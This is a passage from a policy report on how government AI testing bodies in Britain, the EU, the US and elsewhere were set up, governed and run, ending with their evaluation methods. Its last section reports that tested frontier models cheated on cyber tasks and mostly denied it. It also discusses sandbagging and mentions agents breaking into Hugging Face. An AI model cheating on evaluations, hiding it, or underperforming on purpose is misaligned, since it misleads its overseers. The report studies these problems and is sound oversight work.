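Getting access to models was slower. By June 2023 developers had promised early or priority access, but at the end of October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) was still "working in collaboration" with them to secure it. The institute had begun testing unreleased models by 5 February 2024, so turning the public promise into a working arrangement took between four and eight months, even with the prime minister's backing.

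The taskforce first produced a set of ten-minute demonstrations for the summit on 1 November 2023, six months after it was funded. These may have helped to persuade ministers, but they didn't inform any decision about releasing a model. The tests of unreleased models, which began within about nine months, are a better measure of how long the setup took. The institute published its first results after 13 months, on 20 May 2024, covering models already on the market. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) summarises the main findings, including that even basic tricks could get round the models' safeguards.

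Until December 2025, the AI Security Institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, so outsiders can tell when it ran its first tests but not how good they were.

The institute's testing didn't speed up in line with its staffing. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, reported that it evaluated 16 models in its first year. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) reported that the total had passed 30 by the end of 2025. The institute therefore tested roughly as many models in its second year as in its first, although its technical staff had about tripled. The extra staff may have worked on deeper tests or other research, which a count of models doesn't capture.

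### The EU AI Office

The European Commission created the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024. Developers' duties under the AI Act began in August 2025. By that autumn the office had more than 125 staff, but it could deal with developers only informally. *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that the office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026. That was 30 months after the Commission's decision to create it.

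For a year, then, companies had legal duties, but the Commission could not investigate or punish breaches. In July 2026, about three weeks before it gained those powers, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, calling the timing "an uncomfortable coincidence".

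While it waited, the office worked with developers on the code of practice, which Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed and Meta did not. By August 2026 it had a panel of 60 independent experts and channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

The AI Office then used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Mätzler's firm represents model providers, and 29 August was a Saturday, the same weekend that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, posted about the requests on LinkedIn.

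Sources also differ on how many companies the Commission contacted. The Commission said on 1 September that it had written to more than 30, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Virkkunen later said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety, and that a second group of about 20 received questions on copyright and training data. Mondaq puts more than 30 in the copyright group alone, but Virkkunen's account fits the Commission's total better. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies.

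It is less clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, but Mätzler says they were titled "Simple request for information". For some of the AI systems the office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq treats requests about general-purpose models as stricter and says that ignoring one can bring the AI Act's maximum fine for model providers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover.

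A request for information is also only the first step. If the answers are insufficient, or the expert panel raises an alert, the office can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can then order the company to fix a problem or, in the most serious cases, withdraw the model. The office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it demands access and again before it orders a remedy. The office took 31 months from its founding to send the first letters, so a first compulsory test will take longer.

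Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. Those platforms' duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X. It imposed no fines in the first year, but he argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw it in use. That team was larger than the AI Office and could draw on years of experience enforcing competition law. The AI Office has had to build its technical expertise and its procedures at the same time.

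The office will still be growing long after its powers took effect. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The regulation and safety units will have about 111 people if the Commission fills every post planned for 2027. To reach 160, it would have to add 49 more, or about 16 a year from 2028 to 2030, and also replace people who leave. If all the staff were on contracts limited to six years, it would have to replace roughly 20 to 25 a year. The Commission would then have to hire about as many people every year as it hopes to add in 2027.

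### The American institute

The American institute dates from 2023, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2024 it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute's list of publications. The first joint report on that list covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the two bodies tested before Anthropic released it on 22 October (AI Security Institute, 2024). The report came out on 19 November, and a second, on OpenAI's o1, followed a month later.

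The American institute must therefore have had a developer's consent by October 2024, and its first joint report appeared at least ten months after its founding. Britain published the same report nearly 19 months after the first funding. The American institute started later and had a partner with a working test team, which probably saved it some time. The report came out four weeks after the model's release, so Anthropic could have used the findings before release but its customers could not.

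In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute CAISI and partly changed its job. Under the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the centre kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. It was also to assess foreign AI systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

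The table sets out the three timelines, with a dash for each missing date.

| Step | UK AISI | EU AI Office | American institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | March 2023 | 24 January 2024 | 2023 |
| First money | 24 April 2023 | — | — |
| Scientific leadership | Research director named by September 2023 | Safety head in December 2025, scientific adviser in summer 2026 | — |
| Access to models | Promised by June 2023, in use by February 2024 | Legal power from 2 August 2026 | In use by October 2024 |
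| First tests or formal requests | Tests by February 2024 | Requests in August 2026 | Tests by October 2024 |
| First published results | May 2024 | — | November 2024 |

### Speed and legal authority

The British unit was faster mainly because it had no statute to wait for, its parent department already had offices and a payroll, and developers gave it access voluntarily. It also didn't have to write decisions that could survive a challenge in court. The summit gave it a deadline about four months after Hogarth arrived. Money may have helped too. Transformer compares Britain's initial £100 million with €46.5 million for the EU AI Office.

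These advantages don't explain the whole gap. The AI Act's timetable didn't prevent the Commission from hiring a lead scientific adviser in 2024. While the EU office waited for its powers and for access, it could have made that hire and finished the rest of its setup.

Ministers said that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce would have the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, which secured the country's COVID-19 vaccines. But the new unit came under the same Treasury controls as the rest of the science department, whose most senior official was accountable for the money. Transformer nevertheless reports that the design freed the unit from much of Westminster's bureaucracy. These accounts could both be right, because Hogarth reported to the prime minister as well as to the science secretary, and officials may process ordinary paperwork faster for a unit that reports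 to the prime minister.

The vaccine model was also a poor guide to the hardest part of the job, getting companies to cooperate. The Vaccine Taskforce had a large budget to buy products that companies wanted to sell. A testing unit asks companies to show it something valuable and may find faults in it, and delegated authority over spending doesn't do much to persuade them.

Testing by consent gives a government no way to hold back a product, and the dispute over Grok, xAI's chatbot, showed what Britain gave up by relying on it. In May 2026 the MP Anneliese Dodds told the Commons that the institute's pre-release work had not stopped Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review. The minister replied that a number of the cases were already illegal, according to Westminster Brief. The episode doesn't show that the institute's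 tests were bad, because the institute is mainly concerned with threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Commission responded to the Grok images in January 2026 by opening a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, because the AI Office's own powers were still seven months away.

Britain planned to add the missing powers. Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that the government would put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to its "power and independence". Almost two years later, the institute still can't compel a developer to do anything. In April 2026 an MP or peer asked about compulsory safety assessments before companies develop AI with dangerous offensive abilities. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that most AI should be regulated where people use it and that the institute's role is to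 build evidence.

An administrative unit is also easy to move or redirect. Lutnick gave the American institute a new mission by announcing it. In Britain, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to Narayan, gives his departments as the Cabinet Office and a "Department for Business, Innovation Science and Trade". That suggests ministers have reorganised the department above UK AISI. A statute wouldn't prevent every such change, but it could make the body's core duties harder to drop.

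A government can set up a testing team inside a department at once, and pass a law to give it powers while the team learns the work. The risk is that the team does well enough with voluntary cooperation that the law seems less urgent, as has happened in Britain.

### New York and Australia

New York's DIGIT gets its powers on 1 January 2027, three to four months after its first full-time hire for the RAISE Act. Britain's taskforce had a small research team after 11 weeks, so a small office by January is realistic. A team of 30 specialists by then is much less realistic, because Britain took 11 months to build one.

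DIGIT has some advantages over a body that starts from nothing. Its parent department already knows how to supervise companies. The office's first job will be to register developers and read what they submit, which needs less equipment than testing models. Judging whether a safety framework would work will be harder, and DIGIT expects help with that from the new centre at Binghamton University. The university has to recruit staff and arrange access itself, and a delay there could leave DIGIT unable to assess the documents it has the power to demand.

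Australia is at an earlier stage. Ministers proposed a regulator after the late-September disclosure of the Medicare incident, but it can't begin work until Parliament passes the AI standards legislation. iTnews reports that the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would provide the regulator with technical expertise. The regulator could be useful soon after it gets its powers if the institute hires testers and arranges access while Parliament debates the bill, instead of waiting for it to pass.

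One part of the Australian response needs no new regulator. The Home Affairs department has ordered a stocktake of government systems, due by March 2027, to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

### Set-up time and AI progress

A slow start matters more when the technology is changing quickly. One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can complete, counted as the time a skilled person would need for the same work. If this length doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a body's set-up is:

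growth = 2^(set-up time ÷ doubling time)

With a doubling time of seven months, the tasks double in length about 3.4 times during a 24-month set-up, becoming 11 times longer. With a doubling time of four months, they double six times, becoming 64 times longer. The table applies both rates to the British and European timelines.

| Set-up time | Doubling every seven months | Doubling every four months |
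|---|---|---|
| 9 months (UK AISI, first money to first pre-release tests) | 2.4 times | 4.8 times |
| 24 months (hypothetical) | 11 times | 64 times |
| 30 months (EU AI Office, founding to enforcement powers) | 20 times | 180 times |

Changing the assumed doubling time by three months changes the European figure ninefold, and no one can be sure that either rate will hold for the next two years. The measure is also narrow. It relies largely on software tasks with a clear right answer, so it is weak evidence of a model's abilities in persuasion or biology. It usually records the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, so a model rated as able to do a day's programming may still be unreliable at it.

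Growth in task length is more useful for estimating how long a set of tests will last than for measuring risk, because a 64-fold increase also doesn't make a model 64 times more dangerous or 64 times harder to test. Suppose that officials design their tests when they decide to create the body, and make the hardest task 16 times longer than current models can manage. Models will catch up after four doublings, which take 28 months at the slower rate and 16 months at the faster one. If set-up takes 24 months, the tests would still be useful at the end of it at the slower rate, but at the faster rate they would already have been out of date for eight months.

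Legal powers go out of date more slowly than tests do. A duty to hand over safety documents applies to new models as well as old ones, so the AI Office's 30-month wait did not make its powers obsolete. The staff who read the documents find it harder to keep up. Virkkunen told TVN24 that advanced models are becoming harder to assess and that assessing them takes talent, expertise and enough time. The Commission sent companies requests for information, along with guidance on how outside evaluators should test their models.

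## Leadership, autonomy and political control

Governments decide what their AI testers work on, and in a democracy they should, because elected politicians answer for the consequences if a dangerous model gets out or officials delay a harmless one for months. It becomes a problem when the same politicians can also influence the testers' findings. If a president reads a warning and lets the release go ahead, voters can judge that political decision. But if his staff soften the warning first, outsiders can't tell that there was a decision to make.

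### How political control reaches technical work

The most direct form of control is power over the director's job. A director decides which models the team tests first, how long each test runs, and whether to send a worrying result to the developer or have the team repeat the test. Anyone who can dismiss the director has some influence over all these choices without giving any instructions.

The remit determines what the team looks for. In 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce added foreign AI systems to the American centre's work. When a small team evaluates a Chinese model, it has less time for American ones, so a new remit can reduce the scrutiny of domestic developers even if nobody intends it to.

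Officials who approve publication become involved once a result exists. They can make a report less useful by delaying it, even if they change nothing in it. If a report on a model's weaknesses comes out a year late, the model's users spend that year without the warning.

Politicians can also control an agency through its budget, though more slowly. CAISI's appropriation for fiscal year 2026 was the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over that time, models became much more capable and took more work to test. With a flat budget, the centre would have to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly, even if no politician ordered it to.

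### The American centre in 2026

Collin Burns became director of CAISI in April 2026 and held the post for four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him, and attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, his former employer. Recusing him from tests of Anthropic's models would have been enough if the only concern had been a conflict of interest.

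Chris Fall, who served in the Department of Energy during President Trump's first term, took over the same month. In May the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no explanation.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gives the lead on assessing frontier models to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The commerce secretary, acting through NIST, which houses the government's main office for testing frontier models, is only one of the officials they must consult. That requirement, which gives the office its only formal part in the new system, was not in a draft from May, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*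 (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR.

That month the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that the White House was restricting the centre because of national security concerns. No public order sets out the ban's scope or duration.

Also in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days before the model went offline, but Transformer found little sign that the results affected the decision. Transformer describes a struggle between people with access to the president, including the treasury secretary, the White House chief of staff and several business leaders. The account is one outlet's reconstruction of private conversations, though it fits the minor role the executive order had just given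 NIST.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected to the publication ban in a letter of 26 June to the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI's public reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, help American businesses avoid unsafe models (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role and asked only that CAISI keep working alongside it and publish "to the extent possible". Members of Congress were asking about the ban again in August, and CAISI was still not publishing in November.

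Fall resigned about three months after his appointment. The Commerce Department gave no reason, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became the centre's acting director. Raman is an engineer and a former dean at Purdue University, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), so the centre still had a technically trained head, but not a full-time one. Morris, in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, reported that the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but there was still none on 8 November.

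Morris also found that CAISI wasn't among the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", a new White House clearinghouse for finding cybersecurity weaknesses and managing access to some advanced models. This work is close to CAISI's own.

The centre changed its name in the autumn after an executive order of 29 September, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, interprets the order as changing no statute and, for now, using "super intelligence" to mean the same as "artificial intelligence". But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted a narrower one, some systems could fall outside laws written for AI.

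### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the federal personnel office, so none of the four leaders comes from the Commerce Department. The body has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so the commerce secretary is still legally in charge of CAISSI.

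The force could still have considerable influence over the centre in practice. It reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Hindustan Times, and its members include the vice president and the defence secretary. A NIST director would find it hard to ignore a request from them.

The force must also write a report covering standards for advanced models, which is CAISSI's own subject. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* gives the deadline as 120 days. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that work had begun, so the report should be due around mid-February 2027.

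The White House AI task force's recommendations could make CAISSI more or less important. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's vice chairs, wants the government to verify companies' safety claims itself, according to an interview reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. CAISSI is an obvious choice to do this. But Kupor also suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials check compliance, and the government could give that checking to another agency instead of CAISSI. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, criticised the task force for having no lasting strategy backed by legislation.

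### Closer to the White House

In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. An informal arrangement doesn't change the legal chain of command, which runs through NIST to the commerce secretary. It may also leave no written order for Congress to request, which would make it hard for outsiders to find out who asked for a change to a test or a report.

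Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argues for leaving the work to nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. The risk is greatest if the same White House staff handle both the testers and the government's dealings with AI companies, because an awkward finding would make their work harder.

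Others told the Associated Press that the centre could gain prominence and perhaps more money. The dispute over Mythos and Fable supports their view. CAISI was insulated from the White House at the time, and its tests seem to have had little influence because the decision-makers were elsewhere. A short report that reaches the chief of staff before a meeting may be more useful than a thorough one that stays at NIST.

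The old arrangement had done little to protect the centre, which also supports the hopeful reading. The centre formally belonged to the Commerce Department when it lost two directors and its freedom to publish, before the reporting line changed. As far as outsiders can tell, it still controlled the content of its findings, and closer supervision puts that control at risk. More money wouldn't show that the centre had kept its independence, since a government can pay generously for advice it has shaped. Public reports that included some unwelcome results would be better evidence.

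Even if CAISSI stays independent, it could still lose its purpose. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if the largest companies are also encouraged to build their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

### Bills to put the centre on a statutory footing

No statute establishes CAISI or lists its duties. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, wanted Congress to authorise the centre before the events of April. It worried that a future government might impose diversity programmes on the centre, while critics of Trump worry about his staff. Both want a centre that the next president can't easily redirect.

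The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the bill that has advanced furthest. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. It would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year.

Obernolte told a hearing in July that the centre would need "closer to $100 million a year". He had offered an amendment for that amount in June but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre needed. Transformer attributes the bill's lower figure to House rules, which stop a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million.

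The bill's $20 million is less than the administration requested for fiscal 2027 and wouldn't cover even IFP's minimal version of the centre, while $100 million would cover the full version with money left over. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money every year and would keep control over the centre through its budget.

The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or to a separate agency within it. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State. The main argument for leaving the Commerce Department is that it exists to promote economic growth, which a finding that delays a profitable product works against. The Department of Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a move would take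 time, and a centre with no permanent director is poorly placed to manage one.

A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the department. The centre would also license the private organisations that audit AI companies. Large developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. Obernolte and Trahan wrote the draft, which stalled because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. The two have since tried to pass parts of it separately.

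A statute would protect the centre only in the ways Congress specified. It would have had to limit the reasons for dismissing a director to save Burns, and require publication to keep the reports coming out. Even then, the executive could leave the director's post empty or interpret a national security exception broadly. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects the $20 million bill would let the centre do roughly what it does now, "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

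### Britain and the EU

The British institute still has no statute of its own and no more legal independence than CAISSI. It is also close to the head of government, since its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 it got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. At CAISSI, an interim director, a leader with an intelligence background and close ties to the head of government could all be seen as warning signs.

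On 30 November 2026 the institute published a letter warning of serious danger from AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) explains that Andy Burnham, the prime minister since July, had received the letter as a briefing and asked the institute to publish it. He discussed it the same day with the committee of senior MPs that questions prime ministers.

The letter warned that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. It said current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's view that AI systems improving themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer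 in recent months".

This shows that a testing body can work closely with a head of government and still speak plainly in public. It is weaker evidence of independence, because the institute's warning in the letter supported Burnham's case for an international agreement on AI, which he wants when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The warning was somewhat awkward for a government that still relies on voluntary cooperation, but it didn't accuse ministers of any failure. Independence would be harder to maintain if the institute found a serious fault in a model that the government had just bought for the health service.

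In both countries, the people in power decided whether to allow publication. The White House stopped CAISI's reports. Burnham allowed publication, but a successor could reverse that choice just as easily. Burnham's government has also asked the institute to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. This gives the institute more influence, but it may later have to judge developers against standards it helped the government promote.

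The EU AI Office has the most secure remit. It sits inside the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, but the AI Act sets its supervisory tasks, so a commissioner can't remove them by announcement. The Commission still controls the office's posts and appointments, and the two-year search for a lead scientific adviser shows that this can weaken technical work even where the law protects it. The directorate-general also promotes Europe's digital industry, so the office faces a conflict between promoting the industry and supervising it, similar to the one some American lawmakers see in the Commerce Department. One safeguard is the outside scientific panel, which can raise an alert about a model on its own initiative.

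### Research on what makes agencies perform

Political scientists and economists have studied how leadership and autonomy affect public bodies, though mostly in larger organisations with more routine work.

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), David Lewis compared US federal programmes run by political appointees with programmes run by career civil servants. He used scores from the Bush administration's Program Assessment Rating Tool, which rated programmes from 0 to 100, with half the weight on results and the rest on purpose, planning and management. Programmes under appointees scored systematically lower. Career managers had more experience in their own bureau and stayed longer, both of which were associated with better scores. Appointees had more education and more varied careers, but neither predicted performance.

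The finding about length of service probably carries over to CAISSI, because a director needs time to learn which testers to trust and to build working relations with developers. Burns had four days and Fall about three months. The finding about outside careers is less likely to carry over, because most knowledge of frontier models is in private companies, and Britain's taskforce got going quickly under Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur. Lewis's comparison also can't fully rule out that presidents send appointees to programmes already in difficulty.

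*Management of Bureaucrats and Public Service Delivery*, by Imran Rasul and Daniel Rogger (2018), links about 4,700 public projects in Nigeria to management practices in the 63 civil service organisations responsible for them. Project completion rates were 18 per cent higher with a one standard deviation increase in staff autonomy, and 14 per cent lower with the same increase in the use of incentives and monitoring. These are correlations, so better organisations may simply have given their staff more freedom.

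Autonomy in that study meant the freedom of staff to use their judgement, which is separate from a body's relations with ministers. It should matter in model testing, where a tester who sees an odd result may need to redesign the next day's test without asking several managers. The warning about monitoring is harder to apply. An inspector can see whether a well exists and produces water, but a poor evaluation can look exactly like a good one. Testers with a lot of freedom therefore need other experts to check their work.

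*Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Francesco Decarolis and colleagues, 2020) studied US federal offices that buy services and construction work. Competent offices may get easier contracts, which would make them look better than they are, so the study used the deaths of certain employees, which change an office's competence for reasons unrelated to its contracts. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Cooperation among colleagues seemed to explain much of the benefit.

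This is the best evidence of the three that competence causes better results, but buying a building is very different from testing a model. The result about cooperation is the most useful for a small team. A procurement office with hundreds of staff can manage when someone leaves, but a testing centre may have only one person who knows how a particular set of biological tests works. The planned move of three senior officials to the White House could therefore hurt CAISSI more than one would expect from three departures.

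None of these studies measured whether agencies reported unwelcome findings truthfully. An agency can finish its projects on time and keep its managers for years while still omitting results that a minister would dislike.

### Secrecy and publication

Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret. A detailed report on how a model broke into a practice network could help a criminal repeat the attack on a real one. The June executive order provides for classified benchmarks of cyber ability. Keeping benchmarks secret also stops developers from training their models to pass them. A developer that lends an unreleased model by agreement may stop doing so if a report reveals its trade secrets.

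Too much secrecy can also undermine the public safety it is meant to protect. According to Budd's letter, the order lets the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. A developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, so a delay in sharing assessments could leave a dangerous model on sale for longer.

Publishing test results lets outsiders catch the testers' mistakes. It can also build public trust, because people have little reason to believe an official assurance about a model when they can't see the evidence for it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. In his view, this overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. Publishing results about those risks would rarely help an attacker.

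The Associated Press compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results are public. The comparison supports publishing overall results, but not the details. Unlike details of how a car crumples, instructions for getting round a model's safeguards help people who want to do harm.

Officials can often publish a test's method and overall result while holding back the working attack, then release more once the developer has fixed the problem. The British letter gave its conclusions without instructions for misuse, and developers' safety documents list some of the weaknesses that UK AISI found.

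CAISI's ban looks hardest to defend for the DeepSeek models in Budd's letter. They are open models, so anyone can download and test them, and the centre doesn't need the developer's goodwill to get access. There are few trade secrets to protect, and a foreign intelligence service could run much the same tests itself. American businesses choosing a model are most likely to miss the reports.

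## How government teams test AI models

Outsiders can judge a published result only if they know how the team got it. The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network, shows how one such test works. The network has about 20 machines, and a model that already has a way in tries to complete a 32-step attack without human help. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint report by the British and American testers.

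### Getting access to the model

UK AISI tests models by agreement with their developers. The publications list on its website shows working relationships with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, Microsoft.

An agreement between a developer and a government testing team has to settle which version of the model the testers get. Developers protect their public models with classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so a model that refuses to attack a network may still be able to do it. UK AISI has permission to switch off the cyber filters, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). Without that permission, testers can't tell whether a model lacks an ability or a filter is blocking it.

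The two sides should also agree on whether the model may use the internet, who monitors the test, when to stop it and whom to call if something goes wrong. OpenAI (2026) promised to review its approach to these points in August 2026, after outside tests of its models went wrong.

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, sets out three tiers of testing. Automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report. If the results are surprising, the team spends another one to two weeks on tests that involve some expert work. A large jump in ability or a worrying finding leads to several weeks of intensive expert work.

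The White House has asked American developers to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. The first two tiers would take two to four weeks on the British timings, leaving 2 to 16 days for the slower tests, which need several weeks. A team would have to start those tests before knowing whether they were necessary, or finish them after the release.

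### Choosing a risk and building the tasks

UK AISI focuses on models that are likely to match or beat the best existing ones, and has used training compute as a rough way to identify them. It acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems. A model can also become more capable after its release, for example when the developer connects it to new tools, so one test isn't enough.

The team then works out how an ability could lead to real harm, such as how skill at writing code could help someone attack a power company. Doing this well often requires sensitive information about who might attack and how. A team without that information may test whatever is easiest to measure.

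The test also has to match the attacker officials are worried about. If that is an inexperienced criminal, testers should use prompts such a person would write, because an expert's prompts could get more out of the model than the criminal would. Scores also vary a lot between kinds of cyber work, so a model that does poorly at one kind may still be dangerous at another.

Many of UK AISI's cyber tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden on a target computer. Software can score these instantly. For other risks, experts question the model by hand, or researchers run uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. Uplift studies come closest to measuring what a minister wants to know, but they are too slow to repeat for every release. UK AISI uses them to decide what score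 on a faster test should cause concern.

The AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests. Governments can share this work with companies. Scale AI, for example, developed a 600-question chemistry test under a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a task because the testers set it up badly. To improve its performance, they can reword the instructions, change its settings, train it further on similar work, or build software that lets it browse the web and manage files. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get models to perform as well as a determined attacker might.

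Computing power also affects the result. Two 2026 studies on the publications list found that AI agents scored higher when the limit on compute was raised. The limit for The Last Ones is 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A public body that can't afford long runs will tend to underestimate models' abilities.

If testers refine their set-up on the same tasks that they later score, they will overestimate the model's abilities, so UK AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 UK AISI published a trial of ten ways to detect it.

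When an AI model is tested, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a completed task as a lower bound on ability, because the system can do at least that much. A failed task may only mean that the testers stopped too early.

### Scoring and checking

UK AISI often uses another AI model to grade open-ended answers, with marking instructions from experts. It calibrates these automatic graders against human scores. The method is fast, but a grader may give full marks to an answer that the tested model reached by a shortcut.

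*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that UK AISI checked five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. All five had cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers forgot to delete, its score suggests that it can break into a network, even though it only searched a disk.

Someone therefore has to read the record of what the model did. According to IFP, the records for a set of tests can run to hundreds of pages, which is a lot for a small team with a release date approaching. UK AISI has built software, including a tool called Transect, that helps testers find the parts of a long record worth reading closely.

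### What ten attempts can prove

Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts when UK AISI tested it in April 2026. A newer version completed 6 of 10 in May. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the success rate doubled in a month.

A 95 per cent confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. For 3 successes in 10, the exact method finds its limits as follows:

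lower limit: the rate at which the chance of 3 or more successes is 2.5%

upper limit: the rate at which the chance of 3 or fewer successes is 2.5%

These rates are about 7 and 65 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other results on The Last Ones. The first and last rows come from the joint report.

| Model | Successes in 10 attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI | 1 | 0.3–45% |
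| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 | 7–65% |
| Newer version, May 2026 | 6 | 26–88% |
| Best result in the joint report | 7 | 35–93% |

The intervals for April and May overlap from 26 to 65 per cent. In a direct comparison, if the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37 per cent of the time. The newer version may well be better, but these results can't establish that.

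The gap between Kimi K3 and the best model is more convincing, since chance would produce one that large only about 2 per cent of the time. The testers also recorded how far each model got, which is more informative than a count of complete attacks. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5.

Even one success in ten attempts shows that a model can complete the attack, and an attacker who can try again may not care about the failures. If all ten attempts fail, the model may still be able to complete the attack, because its true success rate could be as high as 31 per cent.

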